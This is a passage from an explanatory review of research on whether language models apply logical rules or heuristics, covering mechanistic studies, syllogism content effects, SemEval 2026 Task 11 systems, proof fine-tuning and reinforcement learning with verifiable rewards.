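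Guessing would get about 50% of single problems right. A model that always answered "true" would never solve both problems in a pair, so the last column is the stricter test.

To find out when the models use each part of a problem, the researchers averaged out each part's activations one layer at a time. Removing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers, and the query in late layers. This order was the same in all four models and didn't change when the facts came last, so the position of each part in the text doesn't explain it.

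The researchers also sorted attention heads by role. Some mark the boundaries between parts of the problem, some gather information within a part, and some attend from the query or the expression back to the words "true" and "false". In the Qwen3 models, switching off heads with these roles lowered accuracy far more than switching off others. The roles were less distinct in Llama, and in Mistral, switching off randomly chosen heads also lowered accuracy. Models still relied on the original facts in late layers, more so for the laws that were harder for them.

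A model could work in stages whether it uses rules or heuristics, because even a pattern-matching model has to process the facts before it can combine them with an expression. Chen and colleagues show when each part of the problem matters but not what the model computes from it. They could not tell whether the feed-forward parts store the facts, carry out operations such as "or", or combine the results at the end.

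It is still unclear where or how these models compute a logical connective. Hong and colleagues found that most feed-forward parts of Gemma 2 9B had little effect, which might suggest that attention performs the logical inference, but their experiment could have missed feed-forward parts that contribute. The experiment changed only the query. If a component does the same work for both queries, its output is the same in both runs, and swapping the outputs would not reveal it.

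### Failures that logic does not explain

Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which a model solved both problems. This excluded more than 60% of the data for Llama and Mistral when the facts came first. They say their account describes successful reasoning and does not cover how models fail.

Those failures are hard to reconcile with a general grasp of the connectives. When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B solved 100% of the problems on De Morgan's laws, which involve expressions such as "not A or not B", but 54.1% of the problems built around "A and not A". The second kind should be easier if anything, because "A and not A" is false whatever A is. The smaller Qwen3-8B solved more of the "A and not A" problems (64.0%) but fewer of the De Morgan problems (80.4%).

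The order of the text also matters. On problems built around "A or not A", Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 51.4% when the facts came last. The architecture may explain part of the general drop with this order, because attention in these models reaches only earlier tokens, so a model can't evaluate an expression at its own position if the facts come later. But "A or not A" is true whatever the facts are. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, gaps like these point to heuristics.

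The models may have separate circuits for different expressions, with some circuits working better than others. Or they may use one circuit for all expressions but sometimes fail to route the right information to it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare a model's activations on problems it solves with those on closely matched problems it fails. Nikankin and colleagues did this for arithmetic and found that the right heuristics were usually present but slightly too weak.

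### When a set of heuristics amounts to a rule

A method made of separate patterns can be reliable. For example, "A or B" can be computed with three patterns: if A is true, answer "true"; if B is true, answer "true"; if both are false, answer "false". Each of the first two uses only half of the input, as heuristics often do. But each pattern is always right when it applies, and together they cover all four possible cases. A network that contained all three and never misapplied them would compute "or" exactly.

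The same is true of arithmetic over a limited range. By the Chinese remainder theorem, no two whole numbers from 0 to 989 leave the same three remainders when divided by 9, 10 and 11. For example, 158 is the only number in that range that leaves remainders of 5, 8 and 4. A model with neurons for each of these remainders would therefore always give the right answer the highest score, provided the neurons always responded correctly and contributed equally.

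The heuristics in Llama 3 fall short of this because they have gaps. For example, a neuron for even numbers fails to respond to some of them. Further training might close such gaps, and a model could then get every sum of two-digit numbers right while still relying on heuristics. Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 98.0% of these sums right, may be close to that point.

Logical inference has no such limited range, because a chain of inferences can always be one step longer. A network can store the four cases of "or", but to chain inferences it must also apply them to conclusions it has just derived. Claude's arithmetic is some evidence that a network can do this. When Claude completes "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also feed the 9 into the multiplication, and the model answers 27. However, Ye and colleagues' small networks could use a fact in the second step only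 if they had used it in that step during training. Chen and colleagues tested at most two steps, and when the facts came first, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 92.6% on one-step problems to 82.7% on two-step problems.

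## Do language models judge an argument's form or its content?

The logic problems in the previous section mostly used letters, which mean nothing outside the problem. Most written arguments are about real things, and a model that has read a great deal of text has information about whether their conclusions are true. The content effect is the influence of a conclusion's believability on the judgement of whether it follows. Researchers usually measure it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and three terms:

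| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All sparrows are birds; all birds are animals; so all sparrows are animals. | All sparrows are birds; all birds are fish; so all sparrows are fish. |
| Invalid | All sparrows are animals; all birds are animals; so all sparrows are birds. | All sparrows are animals; all fish are animals; so all sparrows are fish. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so anyone who judges form alone gives both the same answer. The last argument has true premises and a false conclusion, which proves that its form is invalid. The one to its left is easier to accept because its conclusion happens to be true. Someone who looks only at the conclusion gets two of the four right.

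### The same bias in people

In 1983, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard reported that people often judge an invalid syllogism to be valid when its conclusion is believable. Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, shows a related effect with "if" statements. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which cannot break it. People do much better with a familiar rule of the same form, such as a minimum age for drinking beer.

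In work first released in 2022 and published in 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found content effects in language models on both kinds of task. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi review this research in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), cite later evidence of the same bias with other rules of propositional logic, and look for its cause inside newer models.

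### How much believability changes the answers

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and Google's Gemma 3 family. Their 1,280 syllogisms covered all 64 combinations of premise types and used related terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". In one condition the model replied only "valid" or "invalid", and in the other it wrote out its reasoning first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

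| Model | Written steps | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 98.7 | 93.1 | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 98.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 100.0 |

The content effect measures this bias as the drop in accuracy when believability points to the wrong answer, calculated separately for valid and invalid arguments and then averaged. For Qwen2.5-32B without written steps, the drops are 39.1 and 30.5 points, so the content effect is 34.8 points, or 0.348. A value of 1 would mean that believability alone determined the answers.

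When the models answered without writing out steps, the effect ranged from 0.063 in Qwen3-32B to 0.418 in Qwen2.5-7B. The 7B model accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion but only 29% of those with an unbelievable one, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Similar directions for "valid" and "true"

Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded each model's activations just before it gave its answer. They averaged the activations for arguments that the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

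$$v_{\text{validity}}=\mu_{\text{valid}}-\mu_{\text{invalid}}.$$

This gives a direction in activation space. The same method gave a plausibility direction from a separate task, in which the model classified single statements as true or false.

Activation steering means adding such a direction to a model's activations or subtracting it from them. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, steering along the validity direction reversed almost all the model's judgements of validity, and steering along the plausibility direction did the same for its judgements of truth. Steering had almost no effect in the early layers.

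The validity and plausibility directions were also similar. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Averaged over the layers where steering worked well, it was between 0.48 and 0.64 for these two directions in the two models in the table. As controls, the researchers compared the validity direction with directions for "harmless" and "broader category", and those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13.

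In nine of the ten models, the plausibility direction in at least one layer reversed more than 75% of the model's judgements of validity. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.101).

The method may have produced part of the similarity. The researchers grouped arguments by the model's own answers, and a biased model classifies more arguments as valid when their conclusions are believable. Based on the accuracies above, roughly two thirds of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B classified as valid had believable conclusions, compared with little more than a third of those it classified as invalid. The validity direction would therefore partly reflect believability even if the model represented validity and believability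 separately.

The steering result is harder to dismiss because the plausibility direction came from a task without any arguments. But the effect appears in late layers, where a model prepares its output, and "valid" and "true" are similar words, so the two directions may partly represent any favourable verdict. The low similarity with "harmless", another favourable verdict, counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

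### Steering the bias away

If a model confuses validity with plausibility, shifting its activations away from those it produces on plausibility problems might help. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on plausibility problems from the average on validity problems, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at one layer. Valentino and colleagues had earlier shifted models' activations away from those behind biased answers and towards those behind correct ones, which reduces the bias but doesn't explain it.

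In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, though they depended less on believability.

Qwen3-14B's accuracy seems to have improved much more, from 86.5% to 96.7%, while its content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. However, the main results list the same accuracy, 96.70%, for this model when it writes out its steps, and a fuller table lists 98.47% for that condition, so there may be a copying error. The researchers also chose each model's layer by how well steering worked there, which makes the results look somewhat better than if they had fixed the layer in advance.

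### Can a rule compete with a prior belief?

A large content effect shows that a model as a whole isn't applying a rule of logic, but part of it might be. Without written steps, Qwen2.5-32B labeled 60.9% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions as valid, compared with 2.0% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. With believable conclusions, the figures were 100% and 32.5%. These gaps would not appear if the answers depended only on the conclusion. Something in the model therefore responds to form, but it could be another heuristic, such as one that checks for negative words.

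Form and believability may each multiply the odds that the model answers "valid". On invalid arguments, a believable conclusion raised those odds from about 0.02 to 0.48, a factor of nearly 24. If the same factor applies to valid arguments, the odds should rise from 1.6 to about 37, a probability of 97%. The actual figure was 100%, so the assumption fits this model quite well. It fits Qwen3-14B less well, since the same calculation predicts 84% and the actual figure was 97%.

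Prior beliefs work this way in probability theory. They have a large influence when the evidence is weak and little or none when it is conclusive. A reliable rule of inference supplies conclusive evidence about validity, so a content effect shows that whatever the model computes from the form is not decisive. Kim and colleagues' syllogism circuits, which work independently of content but are entangled with world knowledge, are compatible with this competition between form and prior belief.

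Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the prior comes from the training text. People usually argue from premises they believe, so most valid arguments in that text also have true conclusions. Believability would then be a shortcut for judging validity, like the number of rules in SimpleLogic.

### A competition to remove the content effect

SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, devoted Task 11 in 2026 to the content effect. Participants received 960 English syllogisms as training data. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, count 240 valid and believable, 240 valid and unbelievable, 234 invalid and believable, and 246 invalid and unbelievable. The test set for the first subtask had another 191 syllogisms. Other subtasks added irrelevant premises, eleven more languages, or both.

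The ranking used the score

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+\text{content effect})},$$

with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 100. A system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 3 gets 95/(1 + ln 4), or about 40. With no content effect it would get 95, and with a content effect of 1 it would get 56. The first point of content effect therefore costs 39 points, while going from 3 to 4 costs fewer than four.

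This content effect differs from Bertolazzi and colleagues'. It averages the sizes of four accuracy gaps, two between believable and unbelievable arguments and two between valid and invalid ones. A system that is reluctant to answer "valid" therefore gets a large content effect even if it ignores believability.

Akinfaderin and Diallo had a language model extract each argument's form, then used Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, to decide whether the argument was valid. For valid arguments, this was right 50.5% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 53.9% when it was unbelievable. For invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0% and 97.2%. Believability changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points, but the official content effect was 26.28. Accuracy was lower on valid arguments because mistakes in extracting the form usually make a valid argument invalid but seldom make an invalid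 one valid.

### Reasoning in the model or in a separate program

At least nine of the 35 entries in the first subtask had a perfect score. The two perfect systems with published descriptions use a language model only to identify the form of the argument. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrites each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." A short program then checks whether that form is one of the 24 valid ones out of 256. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) took the same approach.

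Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a 4-billion-parameter model to translate each statement into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some", and passed the result to the theorem prover Prover9. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, left the reasoning to a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced the real terms, and also tested a strong commercial model.

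| System | What decides validity | Accuracy (%) | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Table of valid forms | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | Table of valid forms | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Commercial model (Li and colleagues) | Language model | 99.48 | 1.06 | 57.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone (Muhamad and colleagues) | Language model | 98.43 | 2.13 | 45.74 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (Li and colleagues) | Language model | 96.34 | 2.15 | 44.86 |
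| Kartáč and colleagues | Prover9 | 95.29 | 3.21 | 39.08 |

At the lower end, *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a score of 27.80 for small models trained on a mixture of ordinary and symbolic language. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) may be an exception to the translation systems' lead, since its title describes synthetic training. That team came first, with perfect scores, in both the English subtask with irrelevant premises and the multilingual validity subtask.

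Kartáč and colleagues compared ways of using their small model on 500 of the training syllogisms. With Prover9, the system was 95.8% accurate and had a content effect of 2.3. When the model judged the original arguments directly, accuracy fell to 84.2% and the content effect rose to 14.7. When it judged the validity of the translated formulas itself, accuracy was only 79.2% and the content effect was 20.2, so translating an argument into logic was not enough to make the model reason logically. Because the formulas still contained words such as "bird" as labels, the model could still draw on what it had learned about birds, though a preference for one answer would also raise the content effect.

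In a translation system, an ordinary program makes the inference, so a perfect score is no evidence that the network has learned to reason by rules. The network still has to recognise the argument's form, and it can fail. In one of Akinfaderin and Diallo's examples, the model took "There are no humans that are not made of glass" to mean that no humans are made of glass. Muhamad and colleagues found that the French test data used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so "every dog is a canine" became "every chien is a chien", and a valid argument lost one of its three terms.

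### What one mistake costs

The scores above greatly exaggerate the differences between systems. The commercial model made one mistake in 191 problems, for an accuracy of 99.48%. Each of the four groups has about 48 problems, so one mistake lowers its group's accuracy by roughly two points. That changes two of the four gaps, so the content effect becomes about 1 and the score falls to 57.68. Another team's system made four mistakes but scored 95.81, presumably because there was one in each group and their effects on the gaps cancelled out.

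Kartáč and colleagues worked out what would happen to a model with no bias at all. If it has accuracy $a$ in every group, and each group contains $N$ problems, chance alone gives an expected content effect of about

$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}.$$

With 48 problems per group, an unbiased model would show an average content effect of 2.3 by chance if it were 98% accurate, and 3.5 if it were 95% accurate. The system in the worked example, with a content effect of 3 and a score of 40, may therefore have no bias. The researchers found that only four entries in the first subtask had a significantly larger content effect than simulated unbiased models. A bigger test helps less than one might expect, because one mistake in 1,000 problems still lowers an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points.

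Some of the official answers are also debatable. Muhamad and colleagues give this argument as an example of bias: no bikes are cars; every bike is a vehicle; so some vehicles are bikes. Gemini 3 Flash accepted it, though the official label is "invalid". But under the task's assumption that every category has members, the second premise alone proves the conclusion. The argument's only fault is that it doesn't match any of the traditional forms. Kartáč and colleagues found similar cases, and attributed six of their system's ten test errors to differences between kinds of logic. The best systems' scores therefore depend partly on how well they follow the labelling convention.

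### When models write out their steps

In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiments, written steps reduced the bias much more consistently than they changed the model's internal directions. With written steps, the ten models' content effects ranged from −0.006 to 0.147, and every model was at least 89% accurate. Qwen3-14B's content effect fell from 0.213 to less than 0.02. The model was told to keep its thinking short, so longer reasoning might have reduced the effect further. The exception was Qwen3-32B, whose effect was already small and stayed at about 0.06.

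Writing out reasoning steps does not always reduce the content effect. Akinfaderin and Diallo gave Meta's Llama 4 Maverick worked examples of valid and invalid syllogisms. When the examples also included step-by-step reasoning, the content effect rose from 3.83 to 10.11, even though one example included a warning about believable conclusions. The test used only 200 problems, so chance may account for some of the rise.

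The validity and plausibility directions were about as similar with written steps as without them, and steering along the plausibility direction could still reverse judgements of validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave open why the bias nevertheless shrinks. If believability acts as a competing prior, it may matter less because the written steps give the model stronger evidence about the argument's form. The paper's plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations are consistent with this explanation. Without written steps, many arguments lie close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", where a small effect of believability could change the answer. The two groups are much further apart with written steps.

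## Which kinds of training bring models closer to rules?

Training may raise a model's accuracy by teaching it a new procedure or by making it more likely to use one it already has. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, such as proofs, while reinforcement learning has the model write its own solutions and makes the successful ones more likely.

### Proofs with a single rule of inference

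Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, trained language models to write proofs in a very small logic. Its formulas consist of letters and an arrow for "implies", and its only rule of inference is modus ponens. It also has two axioms, which a proof can use at any point with any formulas in place of A, B and C:

$$A\to(B\to A)$$
$$(A\to(B\to C))\to((A\to B)\to(A\to C))$$

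With so few tools, even obvious inferences take several lines. This is the proof that p → r follows from p → q and q → r:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (q → r) → (p → (q → r)) | First axiom |
| 2 | q → r | Assumption |
| 3 | p → (q → r) | Modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (p → (q → r)) → ((p → q) → (p → r)) | Second axiom |
| 5 | (p → q) → (p → r) | Modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 |
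| 6 | p → q | Assumption |
| 7 | p → r | Modus ponens, lines 5 and 6 |

A checking program accepts a proof only if every line is correct, so a model cannot score by guessing.

Another program generated the training proofs by working backwards. It picked a random goal *h* and a random formula *f*, then made *f* and *f → h* new goals, since modus ponens derives *h* from them. When it stopped, the remaining goals became the assumptions.

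Xia and colleagues varied these proofs with a method they call Template Transformation, which replaces each letter with a formula throughout the proof. In the example, we could replace p with s → t, q with s, and r with t → s. The seven lines then prove (s → t) → (t → s) from (s → t) → s and s → (t → s). The formulas look different, but each line still follows for the same reason. A model that trains on many such variants gains less from remembering particular formulas.

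Two of Meta's Llama 3 models were fine-tuned on 9,000 proofs with depths of 7, 10 and 13 steps. The table gives the percentage of valid proofs on new problems of the same depths.

| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given one to nine examples | 67 | 48 | 26 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 52 | 30 | 2 |
| The same with Template Transformation | 54 | 30 | 4 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 78 | 40 | 28 |
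| The same with Template Transformation | 98 | 66 | 32 |

Before fine-tuning, the two Llama models wrote almost no valid proofs, even with examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning clearly taught them something new, though part of what they learned was the strict format of the proofs. The comparison with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is uneven because GPT-4o had at most nine examples to learn from.

Template Transformation helped most when test problems had complicated formulas in place of letters. With it, the smaller model did about as well as the larger one on the more complicated formulas. This improves coverage, since modus ponens applies to formulas of any size.

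Performance on deeper proofs improved much less. On proofs of 4 to 28 steps, the larger model kept reasonable accuracy only up to depth 13, the deepest in its training. Even its 32% accuracy at depth 13 is an in-distribution result, because a third of the training proofs were that deep. If every step were equally likely to go wrong and proof length grew in proportion to depth, a model with 98% accuracy at depth 7 would have 96% at depth 13. The model must therefore make more errors per step in long proofs.

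Xia and colleagues say we should expect such a decline from any method, because deciding whether a goal follows is co-NP-complete even in this small logic, which means no known method is fast on every problem. But this does not explain failures on proofs that use only assumptions and modus ponens. Forward chaining finds those quickly if we treat each formula as a letter and each use of modus ponens as the definite clause "if *f* and *f → h*, then *h*". Only proofs that need an axiom require a harder search.

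Xia and colleagues tested only formal proofs. Earlier, Morishita and colleagues (2024) translated synthetic proofs into ordinary sentences and trained models on those. According to Xia and colleagues, the results suggest that this training also improves reasoning in general.

### Derivations before language

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a model with 254 million parameters to write the next step of formal derivations, which used 247 rules from propositional, syllogistic and first-order logic. After about 2.5 billion tokens, they replaced the model's vectors for logical symbols with untrained vectors for words and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Anything the model kept from the logic training therefore had to be in its attention and feed-forward layers.

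The model that started with logic was compared with three others: one trained only on text, one that started with artificial languages of nested brackets, and one that started with procedures such as sorting. On 17 tasks, which included string operations, word forms and reading comprehension, the logic model ended with an average accuracy of 87.4%. The model that started with brackets reached 80.3%, the text-only model 77.3%, and the one that started with procedures 76.8%. The logic model also reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the text-only model, a difference more than 14 times the number of logic tokens it had trained on.

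None of these tasks tests deduction, so the study shows that logic can help a model learn language, but not whether the model still reasons by rules afterwards. The 17 tasks include only those on which at least one model with symbolic training reached 80%, which excludes any task that only the text-only model learned. Training on logic improved predictions of ordinary text by only about 1%, the same as training on brackets, and the four models scored almost the same on a standard grammar test. Each kind of training was run in full only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

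### Taking a long inference apart

A model that has learned the rules behind long inferences should be able to use them in short ones. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2026) tested this separately from the ability to extend short inferences to long ones, which is more commonly tested. They use "compositionality" to mean isolating the basic rules within a complex inference, and "recursiveness" to mean applying rules repeatedly to build longer inferences.

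The problems are seven types of syllogism with chains of any length, such as "all a are b, all b are c, all c are d; so all a are d". In one of the harder types, the premises are "all a are b", "all c are d" and "some a are not d", and the conclusion is "some b are not c". Either of the first two premises can be a longer chain. Invented words replace the letters.

Each problem came with about 40 statements and a conclusion that followed from some of them. In the first task, premise selection, the model had to list exactly the statements needed to prove the conclusion. In the second, it had to find a formula for a proof by contradiction. The formula had to follow from the statements but contradict something that would follow if the conclusion were false.

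The researchers fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base, a small model from Google, and GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They trained one version of each on all chain lengths, one without the five shortest lengths of each type, and one without the five longest. The table shows percent accuracy on those short and long chains, with and without their lengths in the training data.

| Task | Model | Short, in training | Short, left out | Long, in training | Long, left out |
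|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise selection | FLAN-T5 | 99 | 84 | 79 | 80 |
| Premise selection | GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 76 | 83 | 82 |
| Contradiction | FLAN-T5 | 99 | 67 | 76 | 71 |
| Contradiction | GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 85 | 88 | 86 |

Leaving long chains out of training made little difference. Long chains were somewhat hard even for models trained on them, so the remaining errors seem to come from length itself. Leaving out short chains lowered accuracy much more. On the harder type described above, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at premise selection fell from 91% to 20%, while for a single chain of "all" statements it fell only from 100% to 89%.

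By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, a model's failure on shorter inferences with the same parts is strong evidence that it isn't following a rule, because a memory limit cannot explain that failure.

However, some of the lost accuracy came from the models' tendency to give long answers, because a list with extra statements counted as wrong even though it still supported a valid proof. Accepting such lists raises GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on short chains from 76% to about 85%, and by 26 points at the shortest length, but makes little difference for FLAN-T5. Most of the other errors in premise selection involved statements that were not in the problem. The models often seemed to confuse one type of syllogism with another that had a similar conclusion, then add the premise that the wrong type needed.

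Vargas Guzmán and colleagues also used the fine-tuned models to guide an ordinary proof program. On a sample of valid conclusions, the program typically needed about 500,000 steps to find a proof on its own, compared with about 250 with a model's guidance. If the guidance fails, the program goes back to searching everything, so a bad heuristic slows the search but never produces an invalid proof. Their program was basic, and a better one would probably gain less.

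### Rewarding the final answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own reasoning and a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on code. A correct result usually earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. With GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to each problem. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every answer fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

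Researchers often judge the outcome by pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second never. These are the average scores:

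| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

Pass@k is not very informative for yes-or-no questions in logic, because random guessing would produce at least one right answer in ten attempts at a question 99.9% of the time. It is more useful when the answer is hard to guess or when a program checks the whole proof.

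### Do base models already have the answers?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the pattern in the table above in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

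Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved at least once. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where solutions must pass a set of tests. The researchers found that the base model could already produce the kinds of solutions the trained model wrote. They concluded that the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tested helped models use their existing abilities better, whereas distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could add new ones.

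*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one 72% of the time. By the time a correct answer appears, training may already have committed the model to a different approach.

A fall in overall pass@k can also hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while the model lost the ability to solve other problems. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. But failing 256 times does not prove that the base model could not solve a problem. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts fails all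 256 about 60% of the time, so some of these problems could appear newly solvable just because the model tried them again.

A model can make real gains on such problems without learning a new step of reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the chain about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 128 attempts almost always fail. If practice on easier problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model completes the chain 36% of the time. It can now solve a problem that looked impossible. It only makes the same steps more reliably, but that is still a large advance for inferences of many steps.

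Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. This would matter for logic, because a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly using a faulty argument.

### A puzzle family with no successes

The opposing side needs a case in which a model goes from no success to reliable success. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) reported such gains in *ProRL* after unusually long reinforcement learning. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the gains came on letter-grid puzzles that the base model did poorly on. But ProRL's training data covered many kinds of problem, which makes it hard to tell where a new ability came from. Sun and colleagues therefore built DELTA, a collection of programming problems in separate families.

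One group of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours, and the player builds a factory that reads the tape and accepts or rejects the robot. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. Some parts of a factory remove the first colour from the tape and route the robot according to that colour, and others add a colour to the end.

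In the HAS family, a factory must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given pattern. For "blue, then red", two reading parts are enough. The first discards colours until it finds a blue, then sends the robot to the second. The second discards any further blues and accepts the robot when it finds a red. The experiment's puzzles had longer patterns, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the HAS test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved nothing because the model never produced a correct program to reward.

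Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, so a program that handled seven of ten test tapes correctly would earn 0.7 instead of 0. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while the share of fully correct programs stayed below 0.01%. Partial credit probably rewards heuristics. For example, if the task is to accept only tapes that contain a certain pattern, a program that rejects every tape still earns credit for all the tapes without it.

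Training succeeded when it used partial credit only as a warm-up and then switched to rewarding fully correct programs. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Then the rate rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles. The number of attempts may help explain how the model could learn despite the long plateau. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 programs, so even a 0.5% success rate would produce about four correct programs per step.

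This is the strongest evidence in the dispute that reinforcement learning can teach a procedure. The model became more consistent at puzzles it could already solve sometimes, and it also solved patterns it had not trained on. Still, the base model may have known how to search for a pattern in an ordinary programming language, in which case it learned to carry out that method with unfamiliar parts. The warm-up also gave it information that a plain right-or-wrong reward does not.

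With the same method on a harder family called PREPEND, partial credit rose a little, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on other families could replace the warm-up for HAS only if they were related to it. Training on puzzles about matching more general patterns led to near-complete success, while training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

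### How far the new skill transfers

Sun and colleagues tested transfer with a different set of problems, in which the model writes a program to simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. They trained the same model on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds. The base model could already solve a few of these, so they used no warm-up. After a long plateau, accuracy on the training problems again jumped, reaching about 70% at around step 200.

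The trained model solved 70% to 85% of new basic problems. Among harder versions, it solved 50% to 75% of the easiest, 15% to 50% of the medium ones and less than 10% of the hardest. It did well on new combinations of skills it had practised separately. For example, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined a moving container with gravity, compared with almost none before training. But its accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those where the balls' starting positions make them repeat the same path for ever.

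The success with combinations is the most encouraging result for rule learning, since a reasoner who knows two rules should be able to use them together. Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: programs are easy to combine. A model can write one piece of code for gravity and another for the container and put both in the same program. In their earlier work on mathematics, where combining two skills can require a new plan, models found combinations harder.

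### Why the mixture of difficulties matters

Theoretical work offers one explanation for long plateaus and sudden jumps. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Yu Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer that must apply a series of operations in the right order and write down each result. It receives a reward only if the final result is correct. Its feed-forward part already performs each operation perfectly, so it only has to learn which operation comes next.

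A model that chose an operation at random at each step would follow the right order once in 27 attempts with three operations, and once in 10 billion with ten. The researchers prove that training on short problems succeeds, but that beyond a critical length the starting model gets almost no signal from the reward. Supervised training on the intermediate results can work beyond that length because it corrects the model at every step.

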